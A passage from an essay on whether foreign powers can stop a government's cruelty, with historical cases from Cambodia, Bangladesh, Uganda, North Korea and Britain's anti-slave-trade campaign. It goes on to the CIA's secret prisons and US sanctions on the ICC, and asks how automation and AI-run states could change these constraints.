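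A boycott of a self-sufficient state would fail even if every other country joined. If the state still exported, its customers might depend on it, and an embargo would then hurt only the countries imposing it.

### When a state no longer wants to keep people

Soviet leaders restricted emigration partly because they needed the people who wanted to leave. At the March 1973 Politburo meeting, Andropov warned that doctors and engineers were leaving and that even academicians had begun to apply. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 after some 2.7 million people, many of them young and skilled, had left in twelve years. Between the early 1960s and 1989, it also sold about 33,000 prisoners to West Germany for goods worth more than three billion marks.

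A government that runs on machines has much less to gain from locking people in. The condition's G, the ruler's gain from keeping them, might be close to zero, and then even a weak threat could open the border. Foreigners might find it easier to get victims out of an automated state than to stop it from persecuting those who stayed. The state might even expel victims without being asked. The Soviet Union did this to people it considered more harmful than useful. In January 1974 the Politburo discussed whether to jail or deport the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, according to Bukovsky Archive's *Imprison Solzhenitsyn or deport him?* (2016), and in February it put him on a plane to West Germany while thousands of refuseniks waited for visas.

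Some rulers would still refuse to let people leave. They might fear what exiles would say abroad, hold prisoners for ransom, or want them to suffer. Rulers also sometimes expel people against their own interests. In August 1972, Idi Amin announced that he would expel Uganda's Asian minority, although its members ran much of the country's trade. About 50,000 left within three months, and the economy suffered badly.

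People who are free to leave still need a country that will take them. When President Carter raised freedom of emigration with Deng Xiaoping in 1979, Deng offered, by Carter's account, to send him ten million Chinese. Carter did not take up the offer. Soviet Jews were unusually lucky, because Israel gives citizenship to almost any Jew who asks for it and the United States admitted many of them as refugees. In 1975 some 37% of those who left with Israeli visas settled outside Israel. But when emigration soared in 1989, the United States limited refugees from the whole Soviet Union to 50,000 a year, and most of the Jews who left after that went to Israel. Persecuted Russians and Ukrainians with no foreign country to claim them had a much harder time getting out.

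Jews in Nazi Germany could not go to Israel, which did not yet exist. For most of the 1930s the government robbed them and pressed them to leave. In July 1938 delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss the refugees, and nearly all of them said their countries could not take many more. Germany banned Jewish emigration in October 1941, after it had begun murdering Jews in the Soviet territory it had conquered. A state that has no use for a minority may let its members leave, but it may kill them if no other country admits them.

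Other automated countries might be able to house and feed refugees at little cost, but they might still refuse to let them in. The countries at the 1938 Évian Conference could have afforded to take in half a million German and Austrian Jews, but most declined to admit more refugees.

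## Cambodia in 1979 and the protection that nuclear weapons give

When persecuted people cannot leave a country, foreigners can save them only by stopping the persecution there. A Vietnamese army did this in Cambodia in January 1979, when it drove out the Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot that had ruled since April 1975. The Khmer Rouge had emptied the cities, forced almost everyone to work in the fields and executed people they suspected of disloyalty. Many others died of hunger, exhaustion or untreated disease.

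Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, estimated the death toll by comparing the number of Cambodians who survived with the number who would have been alive at normal death rates. Because the records are poor, he repeated the calculation with many combinations of plausible assumptions. His 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 2.8 million extra deaths, with a middle value of 1.9 million, or 21% of the population. Earlier estimates ranged from 741,000 to 3.3 million. The highest came from the government that Vietnam installed, which added up reports of deaths without checking for people counted twice. Cambodia Tribunal Monitor's *KRT Releases Demographic Survey Results* (2010) reports that two demographers working for the tribunal that tried Khmer Rouge leaders put the toll at 1.75 to 2.2 million, including 800,000 to 1.3 million violent deaths. At Heuveline's middle value, about 42,000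 people died in an average month, so an invasion a year earlier might have saved half a million people.

### Why Vietnam invaded

Khmer Rouge soldiers began attacking Vietnamese territory in May 1975, within weeks of taking power. Their leaders feared that Vietnam meant to dominate Cambodia, and they wanted the Mekong Delta, which Cambodia had lost to Vietnam long before. After a large Cambodian attack in April 1977, Vietnam counterattacked at the end of the year and then withdrew, but Pol Pot would not negotiate seriously. In April 1978 his troops killed 3,157 civilians in the Vietnamese village of Ba Chuc, according to Hanoi Times' *Vietnam's involvement in fights against Pol Pot a defensive war*. On 25 December some 150,000 Vietnamese soldiers invaded Cambodia, and on 7 January 1979 they took Phnom Penh, the capital.

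Vietnam acted mainly for its own security. It faced raids in the south-west and growing clashes in the north with China, the Khmer Rouge's ally, and it had Soviet backing. In an interview reported by Hanoi Times, a Vietnamese general told a government-run news site that the campaign was defensive, and his government's earlier conduct supports him. In 1976, with the killing well under way, Vietnam was still exchanging friendly messages with Pol Pot's government. Vietnamese diplomats later told the United Nations that Cambodians had overthrown Pol Pot themselves, rather than claiming that Vietnam's army had rescued anyone.

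The threat of invasion therefore did nothing to restrain Pol Pot. His government could have avoided being overthrown by leaving Vietnam alone, even if it had continued to kill Cambodians. The threat even made the killing worse. In 1978 Pol Pot decided that people in the eastern provinces were secretly on Vietnam's side, and his forces killed tens of thousands of them, perhaps more than 100,000. Some of his officers fled to Vietnam to escape the purges, and two of them, Heng Samrin and Hun Sen, later led the government that replaced him. A ruler with an army of machines could carry out such a purge without losing officers to his enemies.

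Other governments punished Vietnam for the invasion. China attacked it on 17 February 1979 and withdrew a month later, after tens of thousands of people had died. The ousted government kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations for more than a decade, from 1982 as part of a coalition. The French delegate told the Security Council that it would be extremely dangerous to let foreigners overthrow a government because it was detestable. Vietnam's non-communist neighbours agreed. A tribute in *The Third Indochina War* (2025) to Thailand's former prime minister Prem Tinsulanonda praises those neighbours for denying legitimacy to an invasion and so protecting the other countries of the region.

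That was a reasonable fear for small states, but acting on it meant helping a government that had killed about a fifth of its people. Vietnam stayed until 1989 and lost at least 15,000 soldiers. According to *The Two-Faced Enemy in Cambodia* (2024), Vietnam's political elite now considers the invasion justified and the ten-year occupation a costly mistake. Vietnam's experience would have given little encouragement to a government that wanted to stop a massacre abroad purely out of sympathy.

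### India in 1971 and Tanzania in 1979

Two other invasions in the same decade ended mass killings in much the same way. In March 1971 Pakistan's army began killing Bengalis in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, after a Bengali party had won the national election. Estimates of the dead range from about 300,000 to three million. About 9.9 million people fled to India, where many died in badly supplied camps (Adhikari, Islam and colleagues, 2025, *Death toll among the Bangladeshi refugees of the 1971 war*). India armed Bengali guerrillas, full-scale war began on 3 December, and the Pakistani forces in the east surrendered thirteen days later. India wanted the refugees to go home, but it also wanted to split its main rival in two.

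Tanzania invaded Uganda after Idi Amin's troops seized a strip of Tanzanian territory in October 1978. Amin's government had killed perhaps 300,000 people by then. President Julius Nyerere of Tanzania had denounced Amin for years but sent troops to Amin's capital only after the attack. Amin fled in April 1979. But the next elected government fought a civil war in which, by some estimates, its soldiers killed as many civilians as Amin's had.

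All three rescuers were neighbours with their own reasons to fight, and each faced an army it could beat within months. Cambodia and Uganda had no nuclear weapons, and Pakistan did not yet have any. A self-sufficient state might give its neighbours neither a reason of their own to invade nor a good chance of winning quickly. It could seal its border to keep refugees in, refrain from raids and still torture its own people, and automated factories could supply it with strong conventional defences.

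Defeat in 1971 persuaded Pakistan's leaders that they needed nuclear weapons. In January 1972, a few weeks after the surrender, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto met the country's scientists and started a programme to build them. If the Pakistani army began another massacre today, India could not invade to stop it without risking a nuclear attack on its own cities.

### Governments that foreigners have removed

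Foreign powers have overthrown governments fairly often. The political scientist Alexander Downes counts 120 leaders whom other states removed between 1816 and 2011, according to the encyclopedia article *Regime change*. *Overthrowing Governments Is a Giant Failure*, from the anti-war group World BEYOND War, reports that the United States took part in 33 of his cases, Britain and the Soviet Union in 16 each, and Guatemala in eight.

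Nobody has yet removed a nuclear-armed government in this way. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, counting South Africa, which later dismantled them. The nearest to an exception is Pakistan in 2022, when parliament voted out Prime Minister Imran Khan. He blamed Washington, but American officials denied it, and no foreign force was involved.

From 1816 to 2011, the world's states accumulated about 16,000 country-years, so 120 removals by foreigners means a risk of roughly 0.75% per state per year. Nuclear-armed states had accumulated about 370 country-years by 2011. At the average risk, nearly three removals would be expected among them, and the chance of none would be about 6%. The absence of any removals suggests that nuclear weapons give some protection, but most nuclear powers were already too strong for anyone to overthrow. Belfer Center's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely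 a Path to Democracy*, a summary of work by Downes and Jonathan Monten, notes that weak or poor states are the most vulnerable.

North Korea is poor and has powerful enemies, so it is a better test case, but it survived for half a century before it first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In June 1994 the United States was planning to bomb its reactor site at Yongbyon. *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (Park and Kidron, 2026) describes how South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, pleaded with Washington not to attack, saying that war would kill countless people and ruin the economy. Fourteen years later he privately told an American diplomat that he regretted having done so. The paper argues that Israel stopped Iraq, Syria and Iran from getting the bomb because it was willing to accept the consequences of using force, while South Korea was not. The threat to Seoul from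 ordinary artillery was enough to prevent an attack in 1994, and nuclear weapons have since made attacking North Korea far more dangerous.

### What North Korea learned from Libya

Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, agreed in December 2003 to give up his nuclear programme, which was still far from producing a bomb. Western governments rewarded him with better relations and, as PRI (2011) recounts, held up the "Libya model" to North Korea. According to 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011), a South Korean newspaper reported in 2005 that the country's foreign minister, Ban Ki-moon, had gone to Libya to ask Gaddafi to persuade Kim Jong Il to disarm.

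In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his troops advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi. The Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, and the United States, Britain, France and their allies began air strikes on 19 March. Rebels captured and killed Gaddafi in October. Supporters say the strikes prevented a massacre in Benghazi. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argues that Gaddafi was close to winning and that the intervention prolonged the war and multiplied the death toll.

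Within days, on 22 March, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman called Libya's disarmament "a mode of aggression" in which the Americans had used "sweet words" about security and better relations, according to the English version in Workers World's *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*. Reuters' *North Korea Cites ‘Tragedy’ of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs* (2013) reported that after its third nuclear test that year, the government again pointed to the "tragic consequences" for countries that had given in to American pressure. In March 2026, weeks after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Kim Jong Un told his parliament that events had proved him right to reject "sweet talk" about disarming, according to CNN's *Kim Jong Un uses Iran war to justify North Korea’s decision*.

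These statements are propaganda, and North Korea had tested two bombs before Gaddafi fell, so Libya can only have confirmed a decision it had already made. But the lesson has some merit. Scott Snyder of the Council on Foreign Relations quotes an unnamed South Korean who expected North Korea's leaders to threaten to use nuclear weapons if they were about to lose power, which would change everyone's strategy even if they were bluffing. Marco Rubio, the American Secretary of State, also thinks that Kim Jong Un wants the weapons so that he can stay in power, according to the journalist Jooheon Kim's *Rubio says Kim Jong Un wants nukes for regime survival* (2026). A Wilson Center publication warns that dictators now have a personal interest in keeping nuclear programmes, because people now associate giving them up with a leader's death. Removing one cruel ruler by force may therefore push other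 rulers towards nuclear weapons, which would make those rulers impossible to remove.

Nuclear weapons might have kept foreign aircraft away from Gaddafi, but they would not have stopped Libyans from revolting or soldiers from joining them. A ruler with nuclear weapons and automated police would be protected against both foreign intervention and revolt at home.

### Deterrence and rescue

Nuclear deterrence prevents wars between great powers by making invasion too dangerous. An invasion to stop a massacre is just as dangerous as one for conquest, so deterrence also prevents rescue. In the condition set out earlier, L stays very large but p falls almost to zero. Unless AI makes it possible to disable the missiles first, a self-sufficient state would keep this protection, since missiles do not depend on a contented population or foreign suppliers. The three unconquerable states in Orwell's Nineteen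 Eighty-Four would be the extreme case.

If Pol Pot had possessed a few nuclear missiles in 1978, Vietnam would still have defended its villages against Cambodian raids. States do fight nuclear powers when they have to, as Vietnam fought China in early 1979. But Vietnam would probably have stopped near the border rather than take Phnom Penh and risk a nuclear strike on Ho Chi Minh City. The raids might have ended while the killing inside Cambodia went on.

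The argument can exaggerate how likely foreign rescue ever was. Tens of millions of Chinese people starved between 1959 and 1961, largely because of their government's policies, and no foreign army intervened, even though China did not test a nuclear bomb until 1964. No foreign army intervened to save Stalin's victims in the 1930s either. Size and distance already protected these governments, so nuclear weapons did little to reduce their subjects' chance of rescue. The weapons matter most for a state like Cambodia, which a neighbour could otherwise defeat quickly.

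Iran's recent experience is another reason for doubt, because it shows that a foreign attack may not rescue people even in a country without nuclear weapons. In January 2026 Iran's government crushed nationwide protests and, according to rights groups, killed thousands of people. On 28 February the United States and Israel killed the supreme leader in the first strikes of a war that President Trump said would open the way for Iranians to rise up. Bennett (2026), in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, notes that American forces hit roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, with exceptionally good intelligence, and that the structure of the government survived. Air strikes without an invading army left the dissidents worse off. Pakistan Today's *War leaves Iran leadership intact amid split opposition* (2026) quotes the head of the Norway-based group Iran Human Rights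 as saying that the authorities used the war "as a pretext to intensify domestic repression".

Defenders of deterrence also point out that a rescue could kill more people than it saved. In 2014 a United Nations inquiry estimated that North Korea held 80,000 to 120,000 people in political prison camps. If an invasion would save 100,000 prisoners from death, and nuclear retaliation would kill two million people in Seoul and Tokyo, the invasion could be expected to kill more people than it saved if the chance of retaliation were above 5%, even without counting deaths from ordinary fighting. This calculation leaves out torture and the freedom of the other 26 million North Koreans, but the real chance of retaliation could be far above 5%. Under a 2022 North Korean law, the country's weapons will launch automatically if an enemy endangers its command system, according to Bennett. The Stockholm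 research institute SIPRI estimates that the country has about 60 warheads (Croucher 2026, *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea’s Little Rocket Man*).

This reply is a convincing argument against invading a nuclear-armed state, but it also explains why the ruler of such a state can be confident that no one will invade to stop his cruelty. The more people his weapons could kill, the more cruelty his neighbours have good reason to tolerate.

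### Whether nuclear-armed governments repress more

If deterrence frees rulers to be cruel, governments might become more repressive after they acquire the bomb. Political scientists have hardly studied this directly, and there is little evidence. Van Buuren, in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, argues that the weapons damage democracy by encouraging secrecy and excluding citizens from decisions, but these harms are much less severe than torture. Only ten states have had the bomb, and several were democracies throughout. Dictators who rule personally, without a strong party or army to check them, are also more likely to seek nuclear weapons, so in a simple comparison the bomb might appear to cause cruelty that was already there.

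The histories of individual countries show no clear pattern. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and became much less murderous after Stalin died in 1953. China's first test came two years before the Cultural Revolution, in which perhaps a million or more people died, but its government also became less violent later. North Korea was among the most repressive countries in the world long before its first test in 2006.

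Nuclear weapons might even reduce repression by making rulers feel safer. *External threats, capacity and repression* finds that threats from abroad directly increase political imprisonment, torture and killing, although they also reduce these abuses indirectly by leading governments to build stronger institutions. In 1978 Pol Pot saw spies among his own people, and a ruler who no longer feared invasion might have less reason to do so. But this would not help people he persecuted out of hatred rather than fear.

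### What deterrence leaves open

A nuclear-armed government can still face trade sanctions, foreign broadcasts and the flight of its people. The best example is South Africa, whose white minority government secretly built six nuclear weapons. Foreign banks still called in their loans in 1985, and the US Congress imposed sanctions in 1986. By 1994 the government had dismantled the weapons and held elections in which Black South Africans could vote. Domestic resistance mattered at least as much as foreign pressure, since Black workers could shut down mines and factories. South Africa's government depended on foreign loans and Black workers' labor, which a self-sufficient state would not need.

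North Korea shows how far a poorer and more brutal nuclear state can close these channels. About 34,000 of its people have reached South Korea since the 1990s, most of them through China, which sends back those it catches. Some 2,900 arrived in 2009. After North Korea sealed its border during the Covid pandemic and added fences and guard posts, the number fell to 63 in 2021, and it has since recovered only to a couple of hundred a year. A December 2020 law makes distributing South Korean films and music punishable by death, which suggests that the rulers take foreign broadcasts seriously. But they still need human guards, some of whom watch the films they confiscate or take bribes to let people cross, which machines would not do.

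## Two dominant powers: Britain and the slave trade, the United States after 1991

North Korea's neighbours leave its prison camps alone partly because they fear its weapons. A state without equals has less to fear, so it could stop cruelty abroad that ordinary powers tolerate. It could also be cruel at home with little risk that foreigners would intervene. Britain after 1807 and the United States after 1991 came nearer to that position than any other modern states. Neither was strictly a hegemon, because Britain had only a small army and the United States could not attack Russia without risking nuclear war. Both also depended on foreign trade and on their own people's work.

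### Britain and other countries' slave ships

For three centuries rival European states had competed in the Atlantic slave trade, and none had made the others stop. In 1807 the British Parliament banned British subjects from taking part, although British ships then carried about half of the captives and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar. Abolitionists expected other countries to follow. Most governments signed promises they did not keep, and slavers raised the flag of whichever country still refused to let the Royal Navy search its ships. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the best-known study of why Britain kept trying to end the trade, reports that slavers carried about 525,000 people across the Atlantic every decade between 1811 and 1850.

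At the campaign's height, around 1850, more than 14% of the British fleet was hunting slavers. The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), which summarises new research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. The Maritime Executive's *Enforcing the Rule of Law* estimates that slavers shipped 3.2 million people from West Africa over the same period, so the navy rescued roughly one in twenty. Richards (2025), in *Bonds of freedom*, describes how officials often forced the Africans it rescued into new kinds of bondage.

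Coercing governments worked far better than chasing ships. Brazil had banned slave imports in 1831 to satisfy Britain, but traffickers landed some 718,000 more people over the next twenty years, and Brazilians joked that the law was "for the English to see". In 1845 the British Parliament authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships. Trying the captured ships in British courts preserved what *The aftermath of the Aberdeen Act* (2010) calls a "façade of legality". In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and depots, and sent parties inland. In September Brazil passed a new law against the trade and this time enforced it. Arrivals fell from about 54,000 in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851.

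Historians disagree about why Brazil gave in. Graden, in *Slave resistance and the abolition of the trans-Atlantic slave trade to Brazil* (2010), argues that Brazilians had come to fear the Africans they were importing. In January 1835 about 600 African slaves and freedmen, many of them Muslims, fought police and soldiers in the streets of Salvador, and rumours of further revolts never stopped. Sceptics reply that frightened planters were unlikely to keep buying Africans so eagerly. The timing suggests that the warships mattered more, since Brazil had lived with the fear for fifteen years and changed its law within three months of the British attack. But Graden also finds that the ships' presence encouraged slaves to resist, so the two causes are hard to separate.

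Britain was much more careful with strong countries. In 1841 it claimed the right to check whether slave ships flying the American flag were really American, and it backed down when the United States objected. In 1845 it had to suspend an agreement with France that let each navy search the other country's merchant ships, because the French public was furious. The United States agreed to mutual searches only in 1862, when Abraham Lincoln's government was fighting the slaveholding South and wanted British goodwill.

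Britain did not try to free the slaves already in Brazil. Coffee planters kept the slaves they had and bought more from the poorer north-east of the country. The 1872 census counted about 1.5 million slaves, and Brazil did not abolish slavery until 1888. A navy can stop a ship at sea much more easily than it can stop a planter from whipping people a hundred miles inland. Britain's campaign is therefore better evidence that a dominant power can end a cruel trade than that it can end cruelty inside another country.

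### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade lost it about 5,000 lives, most of them to disease, and 1.78% of national income a year for sixty years. The same death rate would have meant about 55,000 deaths in a country the size of the United States in 1999.

Patrols, diplomacy and special courts took only 0.05% of national income. Nearly all the rest of the financial cost came from what Britain gave up by leaving the slave trade and later freeing its own slaves, including 0.55% in lost slave trading, 0.54% in lost exports to the West Indies and 0.24% in higher sugar prices. The separate items add up to 1.95%, so some may overlap. Policing other countries was cheap for Britain, which already had the ships. Rich countries later spent more than four times that 0.05% share of their income on foreign aid without commercial conditions.

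Critics suspected that Britain fought the slave trade to control the seas or ruin its competitors. Kaufmann and Pape answer that the West African bases had almost no other use at the time, and that disputes over searches damaged relations with France. They trace the campaign to Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England, who believed that God would punish the country for slavery. The Dissenters were always a minority, but they could decide close elections. Politicians who did not much care about slaves met the Dissenters' demands in order to stay in power, which Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll".

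Britain's trade policy undercut its campaign against the slave trade. In 1846 Parliament began to remove the extra duties on foreign sugar, which let British shoppers buy more slave-grown sugar from Brazil and Cuba. Demand for new slaves rose while the navy was still hunting the ships that carried them.

### How Britain freed its own slaves

Britain kept slavery in its own colonies for a generation after it banned the slave trade. Abolitionists had hoped that planters who could no longer buy replacements would treat their slaves better, but the planters did not. On 27 December 1831, tens of thousands of slaves in Jamaica revolted. Militias and courts killed hundreds, and white mobs burned the chapels of missionaries they blamed for the revolt. Reports of these reprisals disgusted many British churchgoers, and the revolt suggested that maintaining slavery would take more and more soldiers.

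An electoral reform in 1832 gave Dissenters about a fifth of the vote. In the election that followed, 140 to 200 candidates who had pledged to support emancipation won seats. The next year abolitionists sent Parliament more than 5,000 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters. Parliament then freed over 800,000 people, though it made them work for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. The government paid the owners £20 million, about 5% of national income, and paid the slaves nothing.

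Foreign governments had almost no part in British abolition, and foreign example sometimes hurt the cause. When revolutionary France abolished slavery in the 1790s, frightened British conservatives began to treat abolition as a revolutionary cause. Abolition became respectable again partly because Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, which let the British feel superior to their enemy. Rivalry helped a little, as it later did in the American South, but the votes for abolition and the slave revolts came from inside the empire.

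Even after emancipation, no outside power could protect Britain's colonial subjects. In October 1865 a protest at Morant Bay in Jamaica turned into a riot, and the governor, Edward Eyre, sent troops who killed more than 400 Black people. No foreign power intervened. The British government dismissed Eyre, and campaigners including John Stuart Mill tried to have him prosecuted for murder, but English juries would not send him to trial.

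### The United States and cruelty abroad

Kaufmann and Pape believe that modern states almost never sacrifice as much for foreigners as Britain did. The United States had no military equal after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, yet it withdrew from Somalia after losing eighteen soldiers in a battle in October 1993. The next spring it stood by while extremists in Rwanda killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days.

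The United States acted when it stood to lose less. In 1999 it and its allies bombed Serbia for 78 days until Serbian forces left Kosovo, from which they had driven some 850,000 ethnic Albanians. Russia objected but did not intervene, and the allies lost nobody in combat. American dominance made the rescue possible, since Serbia's neighbours could hardly have managed it alone. But the United States did not use that dominance to help Rwandans, because no large group of American voters insisted on it.

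### The CIA's secret prisons

The CIA's detention programme is the best test of whether outsiders could restrain the United States itself. After the attacks of September 2001, the agency held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad. The prisoners were foreigners, so the case is an imperfect guide to how a dominant state would treat its own citizens, but they were entirely under American control.

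In a December 2014 speech, *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, Senator Dianne Feinstein said the CIA had held at least 119 people and that its methods had in some cases amounted to torture. Her committee found that interrogators had used what the agency called "enhanced" techniques on at least 39 of them. They slammed prisoners into walls, shut them in boxes and kept some awake for up to a week. They waterboarded at least three men, pouring water over their faces to make them feel they were drowning. In November 2002 a prisoner named Gul Rahman died, probably of cold, after guards left him half naked and chained to a concrete floor. According to The Irish Times' *US Senate Intelligence Committee torture report*, the CIA held at least 26 of the 119 wrongfully.

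Six former heads and deputy heads of the CIA rejected the committee's report. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) quotes their claim that information from the detainees was essential to finding Osama bin Laden. The committee had concluded that the techniques were not effective for getting accurate information. The dispute bears on how much the government thought it would lose by ending their use.

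The European Court of Human Rights could rule only against the countries that had helped the CIA. Macedonian police seized Khaled el-Masri, a German car salesman, on 31 December 2003 because they mistook him for a terrorist. They held him in a hotel for 23 days, then handed him to the CIA, which flew him to Afghanistan and held him for four months. In 2012 the court found Macedonia, now North Macedonia, responsible for his torture and awarded him €60,000. In 2014 it ruled against Poland for hosting a prison where the CIA had tortured two men, and awarded each of them €100,000. The United States has never joined the European Convention on Human Rights, so the court had no jurisdiction over it. The US Supreme Court had declined to hear el-Masri's case in 2007, after the government argued that a trial would expose state secrets.

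Italy went further and prosecuted the Americans. In February 2003 a CIA team kidnapped an Egyptian cleric, known as Abu Omar, from a street in Milan and sent him to Egypt, where he says his jailers tortured him. Italian courts eventually convicted 26 Americans in their absence. But Italian governments would not press Washington to hand them over, and Italian presidents pardoned some of them. None has served a sentence in an Italian prison. The convictions did make travel in Europe risky for them, and Portuguese police arrested one in 2015.

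### What ended the programme

The CIA took in at least 113 of its 119 prisoners by the end of 2004. By then photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq had caused outrage, the CIA's own inspector general had criticised the programme, and the Justice Department had withdrawn an opinion that permitted harsh methods. The programme was therefore already shrinking when the *Washington Post* revealed in November 2005 that the agency had secret prisons in Eastern Europe.

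The next month Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody. In June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that the Geneva Conventions' minimum protections applied to captured members of al-Qaeda, so interrogators who violated those protections could be prosecuted for war crimes. That September President Bush acknowledged the prisons and moved the last fourteen prisoners to the military base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba.

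However, a law of October 2006 reduced the risk of prosecution, a presidential order in July 2007 let the CIA resume some of its interrogation methods, and interrogators used them on one more prisoner that year. President Obama closed the programme on his second full day in office, in January 2009, by ordering all interrogators to follow the army's published rules. In 2015 Congress made those rules law, so that no later president could cancel them by order.

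Allies did more to end the programme than the court cases suggest. The Senate committee concluded that it had effectively ended by 2006 because of press leaks, legal worries and falling cooperation from other countries. Host governments' objections or public exposure had forced the CIA to move prisoners out of nearly every country where it had a prison. But the hosts had taken the prisoners willingly enough to begin with, and they mostly feared being found out. The Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal campaign group, counted 54 foreign governments that helped with the CIA's detentions or transfers in some way.

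The host countries' reluctance also mattered only because of American law. The CIA wanted foreign sites partly to keep its prisoners beyond the reach of American judges. It had held a few men at Guantánamo but moved them out in 2004, shortly before the Supreme Court ruled that prisoners there could challenge their detention. If the agency had felt safe from American courts, it could have tortured prisoners in the United States without needing another country's help.

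### What theorists expected

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz had warned since the early 1990s about a country with no equal. In an article reprinted as *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (2008), he wrote that no other country could still check the United States, and that theory led him to expect others to balance it in time. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he argued that unbalanced power endangers others whoever holds it, because a state that believes it is acting for justice will define justice to suit itself. His theory did not predict when the balance would return, and it gave no reason to expect the rivals who restored it to care about American prisoners.

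Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in their 2008 book *World Out of Balance* that rival armies, trade, international institutions and the need for legitimacy only weakly constrained American security policy, and that this would remain true for a long time. Their view fits the European rulings well but the hosts' objections less well, although they could answer that a government that moves a prison to another country is not very constrained.

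Robert Pape, who co-wrote the study of Britain, gave more weight to resistance short of war. He used the term "soft balancing" to describe how governments that cannot fight the United States can still deny it bases, votes and approval. His main example was the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when France, Germany and Russia refused to support it at the United Nations and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish territory. Brooks and Wohlforth replied that ordinary bargaining and domestic politics explained such refusals. The invasion went ahead anyway, and the countries that opposed it were defending their own interests and principles about war, not Iraqis suffering in Saddam Hussein's prisons.

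Stephen Walt, also a political scientist, described how weaker countries "balk" by ignoring a request or carrying it out slowly, which is close to what the CIA's hosts did. *Keeping the World Off-Balance*, his 2002 chapter, advised the United States to restrain itself so that other countries would have less reason to unite against it. John Ikenberry, who edited *America Unrivaled*, the book that contains Walt's chapter, thought the United States had already found a way to do this by joining alliances and institutions with rules. These gave weaker states some say and some assurance that the United States would not exploit them, and in return they cooperated without being forced.

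A leading state accepts such a bargain because cooperation takes fewer resources than coercion, and because it expects to lose power one day and wants the rules to survive. AI could weaken both reasons. A self-sufficient hegemon would need little cooperation, and if its lead kept growing, it would have no decline to prepare for. It might still promise to limit itself, but other states could not hold it to the promise.

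### The International Criminal Court

The dispute between the United States and the International Criminal Court shows how a dominant state responds when an outside body tries to judge its officials. The court can try people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity if they are citizens of one of its 125 member states or commit the crime on a member's territory. The United States is not a member, but Afghanistan, Poland, Romania and Lithuania are, and the CIA had held prisoners in all four. In March 2020 the court's appeal judges allowed an investigation that could have covered those prisons. Within months President Trump authorised sanctions against the court's officials, and his government imposed them on the prosecutor. President Biden lifted the sanctions in 2021, and that September a new prosecutor set aside the American part of the investigation to concentrate on the Taliban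 and Islamic State.

After the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister in November 2024, Trump again ordered sanctions in February 2025. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026) reported the latest additions under that order in August 2026. By then the United States had sanctioned nine of the court's eighteen judges and both deputy prosecutors, according to the court's statement, *The ICC Strongly Rejects New US Sanctions Designations* (2026).

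On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court (ICC). *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." The sanctions take effect on 7 April 2027 and will punish companies and people who provide services to the court, which could cripple it (van den Berg, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, 2026). The court is meant to check powerful states, but it depends on banks and software suppliers that a powerful state can frighten away.

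The court's member states have not given in so far. Van den Berg (2026) reports in *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* that on 7 December they unanimously agreed to set up a group of up to eleven countries to negotiate, and did not adopt the American demand to limit the court's power over political and military leaders. Several diplomats had said privately that the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states could be clarified, which sounds like room for a concession. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the European Union to use its Blocking Statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the judges are suing the American government. They are seeking protection under American law because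 the court's member states cannot give them enough.

Even a thriving International Criminal Court could do little about a dominant state's cruelty at home. If a country that has not joined the court tortures its own people on its own soil, the court can act only if that country consents or the United Nations Security Council refers the case. Any one of five countries, including the United States, Russia and China, can veto a referral.

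### A dominant power with machines

AI might make a campaign like Britain's much easier. Automated ships have no crews to die of yellow fever, and the United States might not have left Somalia if it had lost eighteen machines instead of eighteen soldiers. If rescue took almost no lives or money, a small group of voters who cared about foreign victims could persuade a government more easily than the Dissenters did. Rival powers of equal strength could not intervene so safely, because each would have to fear retaliation from the other. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, traces the idea of enforcing humane rules by military means to the fight against the slave trade. A humane hegemon could enforce many more such rules.

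But force that requires little sacrifice would also serve people with worse morals. Kaufmann and Pape point out that the British campaigners wanted to purify their own country and were ready to impose their beliefs on others. They warn that the next moral crusade for which a country makes large sacrifices may be one Western societies would not welcome. A powerful faction might want to stamp out a religion or punish sexual minorities everywhere, and no other state could protect the victims. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes more modestly from the British case that liberals should use force sparingly.

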